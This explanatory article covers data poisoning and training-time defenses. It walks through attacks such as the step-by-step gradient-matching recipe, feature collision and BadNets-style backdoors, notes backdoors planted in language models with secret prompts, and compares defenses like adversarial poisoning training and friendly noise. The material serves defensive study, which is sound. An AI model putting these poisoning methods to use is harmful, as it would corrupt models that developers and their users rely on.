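# Adversarial training and robust loss functions as defenses against data poisoning

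## How does poisoned training data change a model?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes part of a training set so that a machine-learning model someone else trains on it behaves as the attacker wants. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models. Attackers usually insert poisoned data through the open internet, because developers collect training data from websites and user submissions that nobody checks item by item. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) shows that outsiders can poison, at a practical scale, the web text used to train language models.

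*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defenses by when they act. Some search the data for bad examples and delete them before training. Others inspect or repair the finished model. Adversarial training and robust loss functions work during training, leaving the data set as it is but changing what the model is trained to do with it. How that could help depends on what ordinary training does with a bad example.

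### A poison is a term in a sum

A model such as an image classifier is a function $f_\theta$ with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. Each training example consists of an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$. A loss function $\ell$ scores the model's output on that example, low if the output fits the label and high if it doesn't. Training means looking for parameters that make the average loss over all $N$ examples small:

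$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Nobody can solve this directly for a neural network, so training proceeds in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient of the average loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far. (In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples instead of the whole set.) The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so if some of the examples are poisoned the step splits in two:

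$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{clean}} \nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) \;+ \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{poison}} \nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)\Big)$$

The attacker in this setting cannot directly change the learning rate, the code or the parameters. A poisoned example affects the model only through its term in the second sum.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, examined that term directly. They took pictures of dresses from a data set of clothing images, overlaid pictures of coats on them, and kept the label "dress". The gradients from these images were larger than those from clean images and pointed in a different direction, so a hundred of them influenced the model disproportionately. These poisons were crude, and an attacker who designs the image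 with the gradient in mind can make more effective ones, as described below.

### What attackers aim for

Availability poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. In an early case that NIST describes, attackers put spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail into a spam filter's training data. The filter came to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked so much legitimate mail that it was no longer worth using, a failure its owner would notice.

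In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen test input, which the attacker does not alter, and to behave normally otherwise. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) added one doctored photograph of a dog to the training set of a dog-or-fish classifier, and the classifier then misclassified a particular fish as a dog. Accuracy on the other test images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%.

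A model with a backdoor learns to misbehave on any input that contains a trigger, so the attacker need not choose the input in advance. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) trained a traffic-sign detector on images in which stop signs with a small yellow square were labeled as speed-limit signs. The detector then classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained detector, so a routine accuracy check would not have exposed the backdoor. The detector also labeled a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

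The traffic-sign images were dirty-label poisons, since anyone who looked at one would see a stop sign with the wrong label. The doctored dog picture was a clean-label poison, since its label, "dog", was correct. Clean-label attacks matter because attackers often do not control the labels. For instance, someone who submits a malicious file to a shared threat database can choose the file, but anti-virus software assigns the label. But clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with changed labels, according to NIST.

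Researchers describe the attacker's capabilities with two numbers, the poison rate and the perturbation budget. The poison rate is the share of the training set that the attacker controls, often 1% or less. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make to any one input value. For images it is usually given out of 255, so $\varepsilon = 8$ lets each color value of each pixel change by at most 8, which a casual viewer will hardly notice. Researchers measure the outcome by attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or for a backdoor the share of test inputs containing the trigger, in which the attacker gets the intended output. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test inputs. A defense is useful in practice if it lowers the attack success rate a lot and clean accuracy only a little.

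### The attacker's problem has two levels

Suppose the attacker wants a target image $x_t$ to receive the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$, and may add a perturbation $\Delta_i$ to each of $P$ training images. The task is then

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \ell\big(f_{\theta^*(\Delta)}(x_t),\, y_{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\Delta) \in \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\Delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

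with every entry of $\Delta_i$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and $\Delta_i = 0$ for the images the attacker does not control. The expression on the right is the victim's ordinary training. The one on the left is the attacker's goal, which depends on the poisons only by way of the parameters that training produces. For availability poisoning the inner problem stays the same, and the attacker maximizes the loss on a set of ordinary test examples instead. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, treats every poisoning method as either a direct attempt at this problem or a shortcut around it.

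The direct attempt works for simple models. The optimum of a support vector machine, a classical classifier, satisfies known equations, and an attacker can use them to calculate how the solution would shift if a training point moved. A neural network has no such equations. To learn how changing one pixel would affect the final parameters, the attacker has to differentiate through the entire training run, which takes thousands of steps, and repeat this after each adjustment of the poisons. The attacker also does not know the random parameters from which the victim's run will start.

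*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) saved memory by running training in reverse and reconstructing each parameter update on the way back. *MetaPoison* (Huang and Geiping, 2020) differentiated through only a couple of training steps and averaged the result over many models at different stages of training. This method successfully poisoned networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. By a later estimate, crafting one set of poisons this way took as much computation as roughly 8,900 passes through the training data.

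### Gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced an approximation that takes much less computation. If an attacker could add the target image to the training set with the wrong label, each training step that lowered the loss on that example would push the model toward the mistake. A clean-label attacker can't do this, but can alter other images until their gradient points in the same direction as the gradient the mislabeled target would have contributed. The steps below show how an attacker would try to get a certain otter classified as a dog.

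1. The attacker trains or downloads a clean model similar to the one the victim will probably use. This is the surrogate, and its parameters stay fixed throughout.
2. On the surrogate, the attacker computes the target gradient $g_t = \nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x_t), y_{\text{adv}})$, that is, the gradient of the loss for the otter with the label "dog".
3. The attacker picks $P$ training images that really do show dogs and adds a small random perturbation to each.
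4. The attacker computes the summed gradient $g_p$ of these images with their correct labels, and measures how far its direction is from that of the target gradient:

$$B = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_p\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. $B$ is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

5. The attacker adjusts the pixels to reduce $B$, cuts any change that exceeds $\varepsilon$ back to the limit, and repeats this for 250 steps.
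6. The attacker does the whole optimization eight times from different random perturbations and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest $B$.

The method compares only the directions of gradients, because their lengths change so much during training that no fixed set of images could match them. It takes little compute because each step uses only the poisoned images and a single frozen model. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, Geiping and colleagues needed under four hours on one graphics processor. They estimated that MetaPoison would need over 500 processor-days.

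The attacker aligns the gradients at one set of parameters, but the victim's model passes through thousands of others, so the attack may not work. The paper proves that if the two gradients keep a positive cosine similarity and the steps are small enough, every step the victim takes to reduce the training loss also reduces the attacker's loss. In measurements on a poisoned ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, the similarity stayed positive throughout training. In a clean ResNet-18, it turned negative after the first phase, so normal training worked against the attacker.

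With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and $\varepsilon = 16$, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials against freshly initialized ResNet-18 networks. On ImageNet, its success rate was 80% with 0.05% of the images poisoned and $\varepsilon = 8$. But success depends heavily on knowing the victim's architecture. In a CIFAR-10 benchmark with $\varepsilon = 8$, poisons made on one ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against that architecture and 8% of the time against VGG11, an older design. When the attacker used six surrogates, including two VGG11 networks, success against VGG11 rose to 35%.

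Averages like these also hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient matching on 100 airplane pictures from CIFAR-10, using each of the nine other classes as the intended wrong label. The average success rate over the 900 attacks was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked in every trial and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time. Pictures that clean models classify inconsistently during training are easier targets. A defense tested on only a few random targets may therefore look better or worse than it is.

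The technique has spread beyond image classifiers. Text is harder to poison this way because a word can't be changed by a small amount, as a pixel can by 8 parts in 255. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) instead optimizes the probabilities of the possible tokens (words or pieces of words) at each position and then samples a text from them. The method was meant to let the owner of a data set detect whether someone had trained on it. Language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters were pre-trained on data in which less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned, and they learned a secret response to a secret prompt. That pair appeared nowhere in the data, so searching the training text for it would have found nothing. *DPOison-VL* (2026) applies gradient alignment to preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers used to tune models that handle images and text. It,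 too, replaces the victim's full training with a single gradient step.

### Feature collision

An older clean-label attack works on the model's internal representation of an image instead of its gradients. The layer just before a classifier's output turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, which the output layer then divides into classes. Shafahi and colleagues take a base image $b$ from the class they want the target to land in, and search for a poison that looks like $b$ but has nearly the same features as the target $t$:

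$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ computes the features and $\beta$ sets how closely the poison must resemble the base image. When the victim trains on $p$ with its correct label, the boundary between the classes moves to take in both $p$ and the target next to it. In tests where the victim retrained only the last layer of a pre-trained network, one poison was enough in all 1,099 trials, though the task was easy to overfit because it had more trainable weights than training images. If the victim retrains every layer, the early layers adapt and move the poison's features back among those of its own class, away from the target's. An attacker who does not know the victim's network has a similar problem, because the poison's features won't match the target's in that network. To address this, *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and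 colleagues, 2020) surrounds the target with several poisons whose average features match it, so that a boundary that takes in all the poisons is likely to take in the target too. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Geiping and colleagues, with ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch, the single-image objective succeeded 1.25% of the time and Bullseye Polytope 3.75%, against 90% for gradient matching. On the larger TinyImageNet data set, however, Bullseye Polytope was ahead in an independent benchmark, with 44%.

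### Attackers who know the defense

A defense needs testing against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defense, because a low success rate against an attack that ignores the defense is weak evidence that it works. For example, many developers randomly shift, crop and flip their training images because it improves accuracy. In *Witches' Brew*, a basic version of gradient matching succeeded in every trial against models trained without these changes, but in only 32.5% of trials against models trained with them. When the attackers applied the same random changes while optimizing the poisons, the success rate against the latter models rose to 91.25%.

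### Four places to change the training step

Since a poison acts through its term in the gradient sum, a defender who keeps the data has to change how that sum comes about. A modified training step can be written as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_i w_i\, \nabla_\theta\, \tilde{\ell}\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The defender can perturb the inputs ($\delta_i$), weight the examples unequally ($w_i$), use a different loss ($\tilde{\ell}$), or limit how far and in which directions the parameters may move. Each choice depends on an assumption about the poisoned examples.

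Perturbing the inputs makes sense if the attack depends on small, precise changes that further changes can disrupt or that the model can learn to ignore. Adversarial training perturbs each input to increase the model's loss. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) proposed adversarial poisoning training, which uses poisons that the defender generates during training. With either method, the defender must choose the kind and size of perturbation in advance, and the attacker can use a different kind or a larger one.

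Weighting by loss assumes that the model fits poisoned examples worse than clean ones. The trimmed loss, the crudest version, gives zero weight to all but the fraction of examples that the model fits best. A stop sign labeled "speed limit" may well have a high loss early in training, but there is no evident reason to expect one for a slightly altered image of a dog that is correctly labeled "dog".

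Noise-robust losses, which come from research on careless labeling, reduce the influence of examples whose labels the model assigns low probability. This approach assumes that the harm comes from wrong labels, which is true of dirty-label poisons but not of clean-label poisons, however strongly those affect the gradient.

Limiting how closely a model can fit its training data should reduce the influence of a few odd examples. One way is to clip each example's gradient to a maximum length and add random noise, a technique from privacy research called differentially private training. Another is to train only a small part of the model's parameters. Hong and colleagues found that clipping and noise halved the damage from randomly flipped labels and stopped a feature-collision attack that used a single poisoned example. Gradient matching was harder to stop, as one would expect of poisons that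 rely on the direction of their gradients rather than their size. Geiping and colleagues got the attack's success rate below 15% on CIFAR-10 only by adding so much noise that the model lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on clean data.

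## Does training on simulated poisons protect a model?

In adversarial poisoning training, which Geiping and colleagues also call poison immunity, the defender runs a poisoning attack on every batch of training data and then trains the model to classify the poisoned batch correctly. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of the gradient matching attack from 90% to zero. Clean accuracy fell by less than four percentage points, but training took sixteen times as long. Clipping and noise had lowered clean accuracy by more than 20 points without stopping the attack completely.

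### The defender's objective

The attacker looks for perturbations $\Delta$ of some training images that lower the trained model's loss on the target $x_t$ with the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$. Suppose the defender may also perturb the training images, by $\delta$, and tries to raise that same loss:

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\max_{\delta}\;\ell\big(f_{\theta^*(\Delta+\delta)}(x_t),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

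Both players now change the same pixels, so any algorithm that finds good poisons for an attacker can also work for a defender. If the defender knew the attacker's perturbation, the solution would be trivial: set $\delta=-\Delta$ and restore the original images. But the defender does not know which image the attacker has in mind, and has to settle on a training procedure without seeing the attack. The method therefore prepares for an average target, drawn from the data, and lets a simulated attacker respond:

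$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x_t,\,y_t)}\Big[\min_{\Delta}\;\ell\big(f_{\theta^*(\Delta+\delta)}(x_t),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)\Big]$$

This still contains a full training run, $\theta^*$, for every simulated attack. In practice the defender uses the model's current parameters and handles one batch at a time. The algorithm never computes $\delta$ either. The defender changes the parameters instead, and lowers the loss on the target's true label $y_t$, which serves the same purpose as raising the loss on the false one. An earlier workshop version by Geiping and colleagues has an objective closer to what the algorithm does:

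$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x_p+\Delta_p),\,y_p)+\ell(f_\theta(x_t+\Delta_t),\,y_t)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad(\Delta_p,\Delta_t)\in\arg\min\;A(x_p+\Delta_p,\;x_t+\Delta_t,\;\theta)$$

Here $x_p$ is an image to poison, $x_t$ is a stand-in for the attacker's target, $y_p$ and $y_t$ are their true labels, and $A$ is the objective of the attack the defender simulates. In targeted poisoning, $\Delta_t$ is zero because the attacker does not change the target. In a backdoor attack, $\Delta_t$ is the trigger. If the objective is only a high loss on both images, the formula becomes standard adversarial training.

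### One training step

With gradient matching as the simulated attack, a training step goes as follows.

1. The defender draws a batch of 128 images and puts each one into a "poison" part with probability $s$, or otherwise into a "target" part. With $s=0.75$, about 96 images become poisons and 32 become targets.
2. The defender finds the most common label in the poison part and temporarily gives it to all the targets. This is the malicious label.
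3. On the current model, the defender computes the gradient that the targets would contribute with the malicious label.
4. The defender adjusts the pixels of the poison part for five steps, within the limit $\varepsilon$, so that its gradient points in the same direction.
5. The targets get their true labels back, and the two parts form one batch again. The labels of the poison part never changed.
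6. The model takes an ordinary training step on this batch.

If the defender drew a malicious label at random for each target, the targets' gradients would largely cancel and leave the simulated attacker little to match. Using the most common label avoids this. It also loosely imitates a real attacker, who picks poisons from the class that the model is supposed to assign to the target. The imitation is only loose because, with ten equally common classes, the most common label covers only about 14 of the 96 images, so most of the simulated poisons belong to other classes.

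A real attacker runs 250 optimization steps, but the defender can manage with five. This is partly because the defender has the actual model, while the attacker has to work on a surrogate and hope that the poisons transfer to another network. The defender's poisons also need to work only at the current parameters, rather than through thousands of updates as the attacker's must. Geiping and colleagues describe five steps as a compromise between a strong attack and limited time. Even five steps take a lot of computation, because each one requires differentiating through a gradient.

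The defender never tries to identify which images the real attacker has altered. A real poison may land in either part of the batch, so the defender either perturbs it further or uses it as a target. The surrogate targets are in the batch with their correct labels and so counteract the poisons directly, but the attacker's real target is not in the training set. The defense therefore works only if what the model learns about the surrogate targets generalizes to images it has never seen.

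Some common ways of varying training images are special cases of training on simulated poisons. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, simulates a crude attack that lays a faint copy of the target over each poison. Cutout, which hides a random rectangle of each image, simulates an attack that pastes a plain gray patch onto images.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Geiping and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 40 epochs (passes through the data) with $s=0.75$. For most attacks they ran 20 trials, each with a new random target. For targeted attacks, the poison rate was 1% and $\varepsilon$ was usually 16. The defense against gradient matching lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and raised training time on one graphics card from 16 minutes to 4 hours and 14 minutes.

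The experiments also included attacks on pre-trained networks, where the victim retrains either every layer or only the last one. The table's fourth column gives the attack success rate when the defender simulates the same attack that the real attacker uses, and the fifth gives the rate when the defender always simulates gradient matching.

| Attack | What the victim trains | No defense | Same attack simulated | Gradient matching simulated |
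|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | whole network, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | all layers of a pre-trained network | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | last layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Single-image feature collision | last layer only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Gradient matching, squared-error version | last layer only | 95% | 0% | 5% |
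| Hidden-trigger backdoor | last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

The hidden-trigger backdoor is a feature-collision attack in which the poisons have features similar to those of patched images, so the patch never appears in the training data. For MetaPoison, Geiping and colleagues downloaded premade poisons for ten targets, with $\varepsilon=8$. These poisons were designed for training without random crops and flips, so the victim model was also trained without them, and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 81.3%.

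Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, objected that a model trained on simulated poisons could overfit to the attack used in training and remain vulnerable to others. They did not test this because they ran standard adversarial training instead. The last column of the table is evidence against their objection. Models trained only on simulated gradient matching also resisted feature collisions, and in three of the four last-layer tests they did better than models trained on the attack being tested.

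This is plausibly because a feature collision indirectly matches gradients. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) point out in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that a poison with nearly the same features as the target also produces nearly the same gradient in the last layer. But this also means that the attacks in the table are closely related, and all of them spread small changes over a whole image. The defense did less well against Convex Polytope, a predecessor of Bullseye Polytope, when the network's features came from a different data set. The attack's success rate fell only from 90% to 40%, with a standard error of 16 points.

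Geiping and colleagues plotted the features of images after a Bullseye Polytope attack with 500 poisons to see what the defense changes inside a network. In the undefended network, the poisons clustered around the target and kept their own label, so the network gave the target that label too. In the defended network, the poisons no longer clustered there, and the network assigned any that did come near the target to the target's class, despite their training labels.

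The protection weakened only gradually as the number of poisons grew. Geiping and colleagues raised the poison rate to 10%, where the attacker alters all 5,000 training images in one CIFAR-10 class to change the label of a single target. Even then, the defense noticeably reduced the attack's success rate.

### How much of each batch to poison

The probability $s$ controls the balance between protection and accuracy. One research group tested several values of $s$ against gradient matching in two later papers, the one by Yang and colleagues and *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022). The table shows attack success rates, with clean accuracy in the last column.

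| Tested by | Attack and training | No defense | $s=0.25$ | $s=0.5$ | $s=0.75$ | Accuracy: no defense, then $s=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | Bullseye Polytope, $\varepsilon=16$, last layer only | 100% | 90% | 70% | 10% | 92.0%, 88.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Gradient matching, $\varepsilon=8$, 40 epochs | 25% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 92.5%, 88.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Gradient matching, $\varepsilon=16$, 40 epochs | 90% | 35% | 10% | 0% | 92.0%, 88.0% |
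| Liu and colleagues | Gradient matching, $\varepsilon=16$, 80 epochs | 75% | 15% | 10% | 0% | 93.5%, 91.3% |

The second row reports the largest test, which used 100 poisoned data sets that the attack's creators had released. In the third row, the undefended figures match the original study's to two decimal places, so Yang and colleagues may have copied them instead of measuring them again. Liu and colleagues trained for twice as long, and in their test the defense lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points.

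When the victim retrains only the last layer, the defense can adjust only that layer, and a low $s$ hardly helps. Simpler methods did better in this setting. Spectral signatures, a filter that removes images whose features stand out along one dominant direction, stopped every Bullseye Polytope attack. It took nine minutes and left accuracy at 92.1%. Activation clustering splits the training data into two clusters by the network's internal responses and discards the suspicious one. It also stopped every attack, took seven minutes and left accuracy at 91.3%. Adversarial poisoning training took 40 minutes, let 10% of the attacks through and reached 88.6%. But Geiping and colleagues tuned the filters using the exact number of poisons, which a real defender wouldn't know. Bullseye Polytope is also easier for filters to catch because it packs hundreds of poisons around one point. In the from-scratch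 tests by Liu and colleagues, gradient matching still succeeded 45% of the time after activation clustering.

A network pre-trained with the defense can keep some of the protection when it is later retrained without it. Geiping and colleagues trained a base network with the defense, then retrained its last layer on poisoned data in the ordinary way. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 10% when they used the defense in both stages. Someone who publishes a network for others to adapt could therefore pass on much of the benefit without asking users to change how they train.

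### Patch triggers

An attacker may replace a few pixels completely instead of changing each pixel by at most 16 out of 255. Geiping and colleagues tested this case by stamping a 4 by 4 pixel patch, either a random colored checkerboard or a tiny Firefox logo, into the lower right corner of 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Without a defense, the attack success rate on patched test images was 69.9% for the checkerboard and 79.7% for the logo.

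The defender does not know the trigger, so the simulated attack has to stamp some other patch on the images in each batch. Training with random checkerboards 3 to 12 pixels on a side lowered the success rate of the real checkerboard trigger to 29.8%, but that of the logo trigger only to 66.1%, because the model had learned to ignore mostly just noisy patches. Larger checkerboards lowered the logo's success rate to 54.5%.

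Searching for the most harmful patch, as the defense does for small perturbations, worked hardly better than no defense. Geiping and colleagues optimized the patch's contents for five steps by gradient matching instead of picking a patch at random. Training took six hours, and the attack succeeded 62.7% of the time with the checkerboard and 79.9% with the logo. They suggest that gradient matching may be the wrong objective here, or that the defender would also have to optimize the patch's position and shape.

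Cutting 16-by-16 patches out of other training images and adjusting the labels to match the mixed content worked best. This lowered both success rates to about 26%, took no extra time and reduced accuracy by about half a point. The method is identical to CutMix, an existing technique for improving accuracy, so the best defense against patches did not involve simulating an optimized attack. The workshop version had reported a larger drop for backdoor triggers, from 87.4% to 12.9%, with half of each batch poisoned. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, other forms of adversarial training that account for where a perturbation sits in the image can suppress certain patch triggers.

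### Attackers who adapt

Almost any change to the victim's training makes the attacker's surrogate less like the victim's model, so a defense can look strong just because the attacker didn't plan for it. To rule this out, Geiping and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the architecture, the learning rate and the defense, and who trains the surrogate with the same defense before making the poisons. They found this to be the most effective way to attack the method, and the 0% result for gradient matching comes from tests of this kind. When the victim started from a pre-trained network, the attacker also knew its exact parameters. MetaPoison was an exception because its poisons were ready-made and could not be adapted.

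Geiping and colleagues also tested an attacker who accounts for the defense when crafting the poisons, by letting the simulated attack perturb them at every optimization step. Attackers had successfully used the same approach with random crops and flips, but here it weakened the attack because the extra perturbations disturbed the gradients needed to optimize the poisons. They therefore dropped this variant. Their optimizer could not find effective poisons this way, but a better one might.

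*Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) studies a related case, in which the victim uses standard adversarial training. It proposes that the attacker start from a surrogate trained with the defense, then match the target gradient with the gradients of the perturbed poisons, which are the versions the victim will train on. The equivalent here would be to run the defender's five attack steps on each poison and match the resulting gradient.

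The tests also left out several simpler ways to strengthen the attack. For lack of computing power, the attackers optimized each set of poisons once instead of keeping the best of eight attempts, though Geiping and colleagues expected the extra attempts to make little difference. The targeted attacks stayed within the perturbation budget that the defender had prepared for, which a real attacker need not do. An attacker could also match gradients on several defended surrogates at once, which had helped a great deal when the victim's architecture was unknown.

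The choice of targets also matters, because some images are much easier to poison than others. Geiping and colleagues chose their targets at random. Xu and colleagues argue that defenders should identify the most vulnerable test images beforehand and protect those. Adversarial poisoning training picks its surrogate targets at random from each batch, so it is no more likely to pick an especially vulnerable image than any other.

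### Cost and cheaper replacements

Lukas and Kerschbaum (*Pick your Poison*, 2023) observed that researchers had tested defenses of this kind only on data sets with fewer than 100,000 examples. Yang and colleagues did test adversarial poisoning training on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. With $s=0.5$, it stopped all ten Bullseye Polytope attacks, four of which had succeeded against an undefended network. Training took seven hours instead of one, and accuracy fell from 61.8% to 53.5%, a much larger loss than on CIFAR-10.

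EPIC drops suspicious images during training instead of simulating an attacker. In a gradient-matching attack with 500 poisons, only about 8% of them were needed for the attack to work. During training, the gradients of these effective poisons drift away from those of their class, each along its own path, and end up isolated. After a warm-up period, EPIC repeatedly picks a set of central examples in each class, assigns every other image to the central example with the most similar gradient, and drops any central example that has no images assigned to it. At $\varepsilon=8$, this reduced the attack's success rate to 2.7%, with an accuracy of 90.9% after 22 minutes of training. Adversarial poisoning training with $s=0.5$ had reached a success rate of 1% and an accuracy of 90.7% in about two hours.

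Independent tests have been less favorable to EPIC. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, confirmed that it lowers the success of gradient matching at $\varepsilon=16$ from 95% to 5%. However, it removed about 20,000 of the 50,000 training images (40%) and only about 60 of the 500 poisons (12%). This is consistent with the theory that a few poisons cause most of the attack's effect, provided that EPIC removed the right ones, but it wastes many clean images to find them. On TinyImageNet, EPIC made no difference to Bullseye Polytope's 30% success rate, although Yang and colleagues had reported a drop from 40% to zero. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025), which compares several defenses on CIFAR-10, reports attack success rates of 10% to 42% against EPIC.

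Liu and colleagues kept all the images and replaced the simulated attacker with noise. Their reasoning was that a poison has to sit at a very particular point near the original image for its gradient to match, so moving it slightly should spoil it. After five epochs, the defender computes for each image $x_i$ the largest perturbation $\epsilon_i$ that leaves the model's output nearly unchanged:

$$\epsilon_i=\arg\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\zeta}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\epsilon)\,\Vert\,f_\theta(x_i)\big)-\lambda\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2$$

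The first term measures how much the output probabilities change, the second rewards a large perturbation, and $\zeta$ is the limit on each pixel. Training then continues on the images with this fixed "friendly" noise, plus fresh random noise at every step. The attack success rate for gradient matching at $\varepsilon=16$ was 0%, with 91.5% accuracy after 37 minutes. With adversarial poisoning training at $s=0.75$, the success rate was also 0%, with 91.3% accuracy after four and a half hours.

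In the same experiments, uniform random noise of up to 32 out of 255, without any optimization, also lowered the attack's success rate to 0%, with 91.6% accuracy. This makes both methods look less impressive. The poisons came from an attacker who had not prepared for noise. If such simple noise can stop them, resisting them is weak evidence that a more elaborate defense would survive an attacker who knows about it.

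Simulating the attack had a clearer advantage when only the last layer was retrained. With friendly noise, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 35% of the time, and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 79.4%. Adversarial poisoning training had kept the attack's success rate at 10% or less in the same kind of test. This comparison is rough because different groups ran the experiments with different setups. In two later comparisons, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 8% and 10% of the time against friendly noise.

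Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the noise. The attacker used Sleeper Agent, a gradient-matching attack that plants a backdoor, and added both kinds of noise while crafting the poisons. The attack's success rate against the defended model rose from 21.5% to 30.5%. Because this difference lies within the margin of error, the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't break the defense. But each figure has an error of about nine points, so the test could not have ruled out a moderate gain for the attacker.

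Another approach is to clean the images before training starts. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin add noise to every training image, then remove it with a ready-made diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step. This also removes most of the attacker's fine adjustments. Gradient matching succeeded 9% of the time afterward, down from 65%, but accuracy fell from 92.3% to 86.5%. The defender processes the data once, which takes much less computation than attacking every batch, and can then train in any way.

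The 2026 survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* still describes most training-time defenses as largely ineffective against clean-label attacks. Adversarial poisoning training was more effective than that on CIFAR-10, but recent comparisons of defenses often leave it out. Han and colleagues, for example, did not include it among the seven methods they compared with their own, a filter that learns from a few images an expert has checked. With two confirmed poisons and twenty confirmed clean images, that filter limited gradient matching to a 5% success rate at $\varepsilon=16$ and removed about 900 images.

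## Does ordinary adversarial training stop data poisoning?

Researchers developed adversarial training to protect trained models from attackers who cause misclassifications by making small changes to inputs. It also undoes most of the damage from availability poisoning if the attacker made only small changes to correctly labeled images. However, it usually lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about ten percentage points, and it makes some backdoors stronger.

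### The objective and a guarantee

Standard adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the worst loss the defender can find near it:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The defender approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, which starts from a random perturbation, takes a few steps in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts any change larger than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit. The defender computes a new perturbation every time an image comes up in training, so the model has to classify a whole neighborhood of each image correctly. Each perturbation is meant only to raise the loss on the image it changes, whereas in the adversarial poisoning training of Geiping and colleagues, the defender perturbs some images to cause a mistake on others.

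Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that this also limits the harm from poisoning. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the clean data and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ a poisoned version in which no input has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ and every label is unchanged. The ordinary risk $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the average loss, and the adversarial risk $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the average of the worst losses within $\varepsilon$ of each input. Then, for any classifier $f$,

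$$R_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D})\;\le\;R_{\text{adv}}(f,\hat{\mathcal{D}})$$

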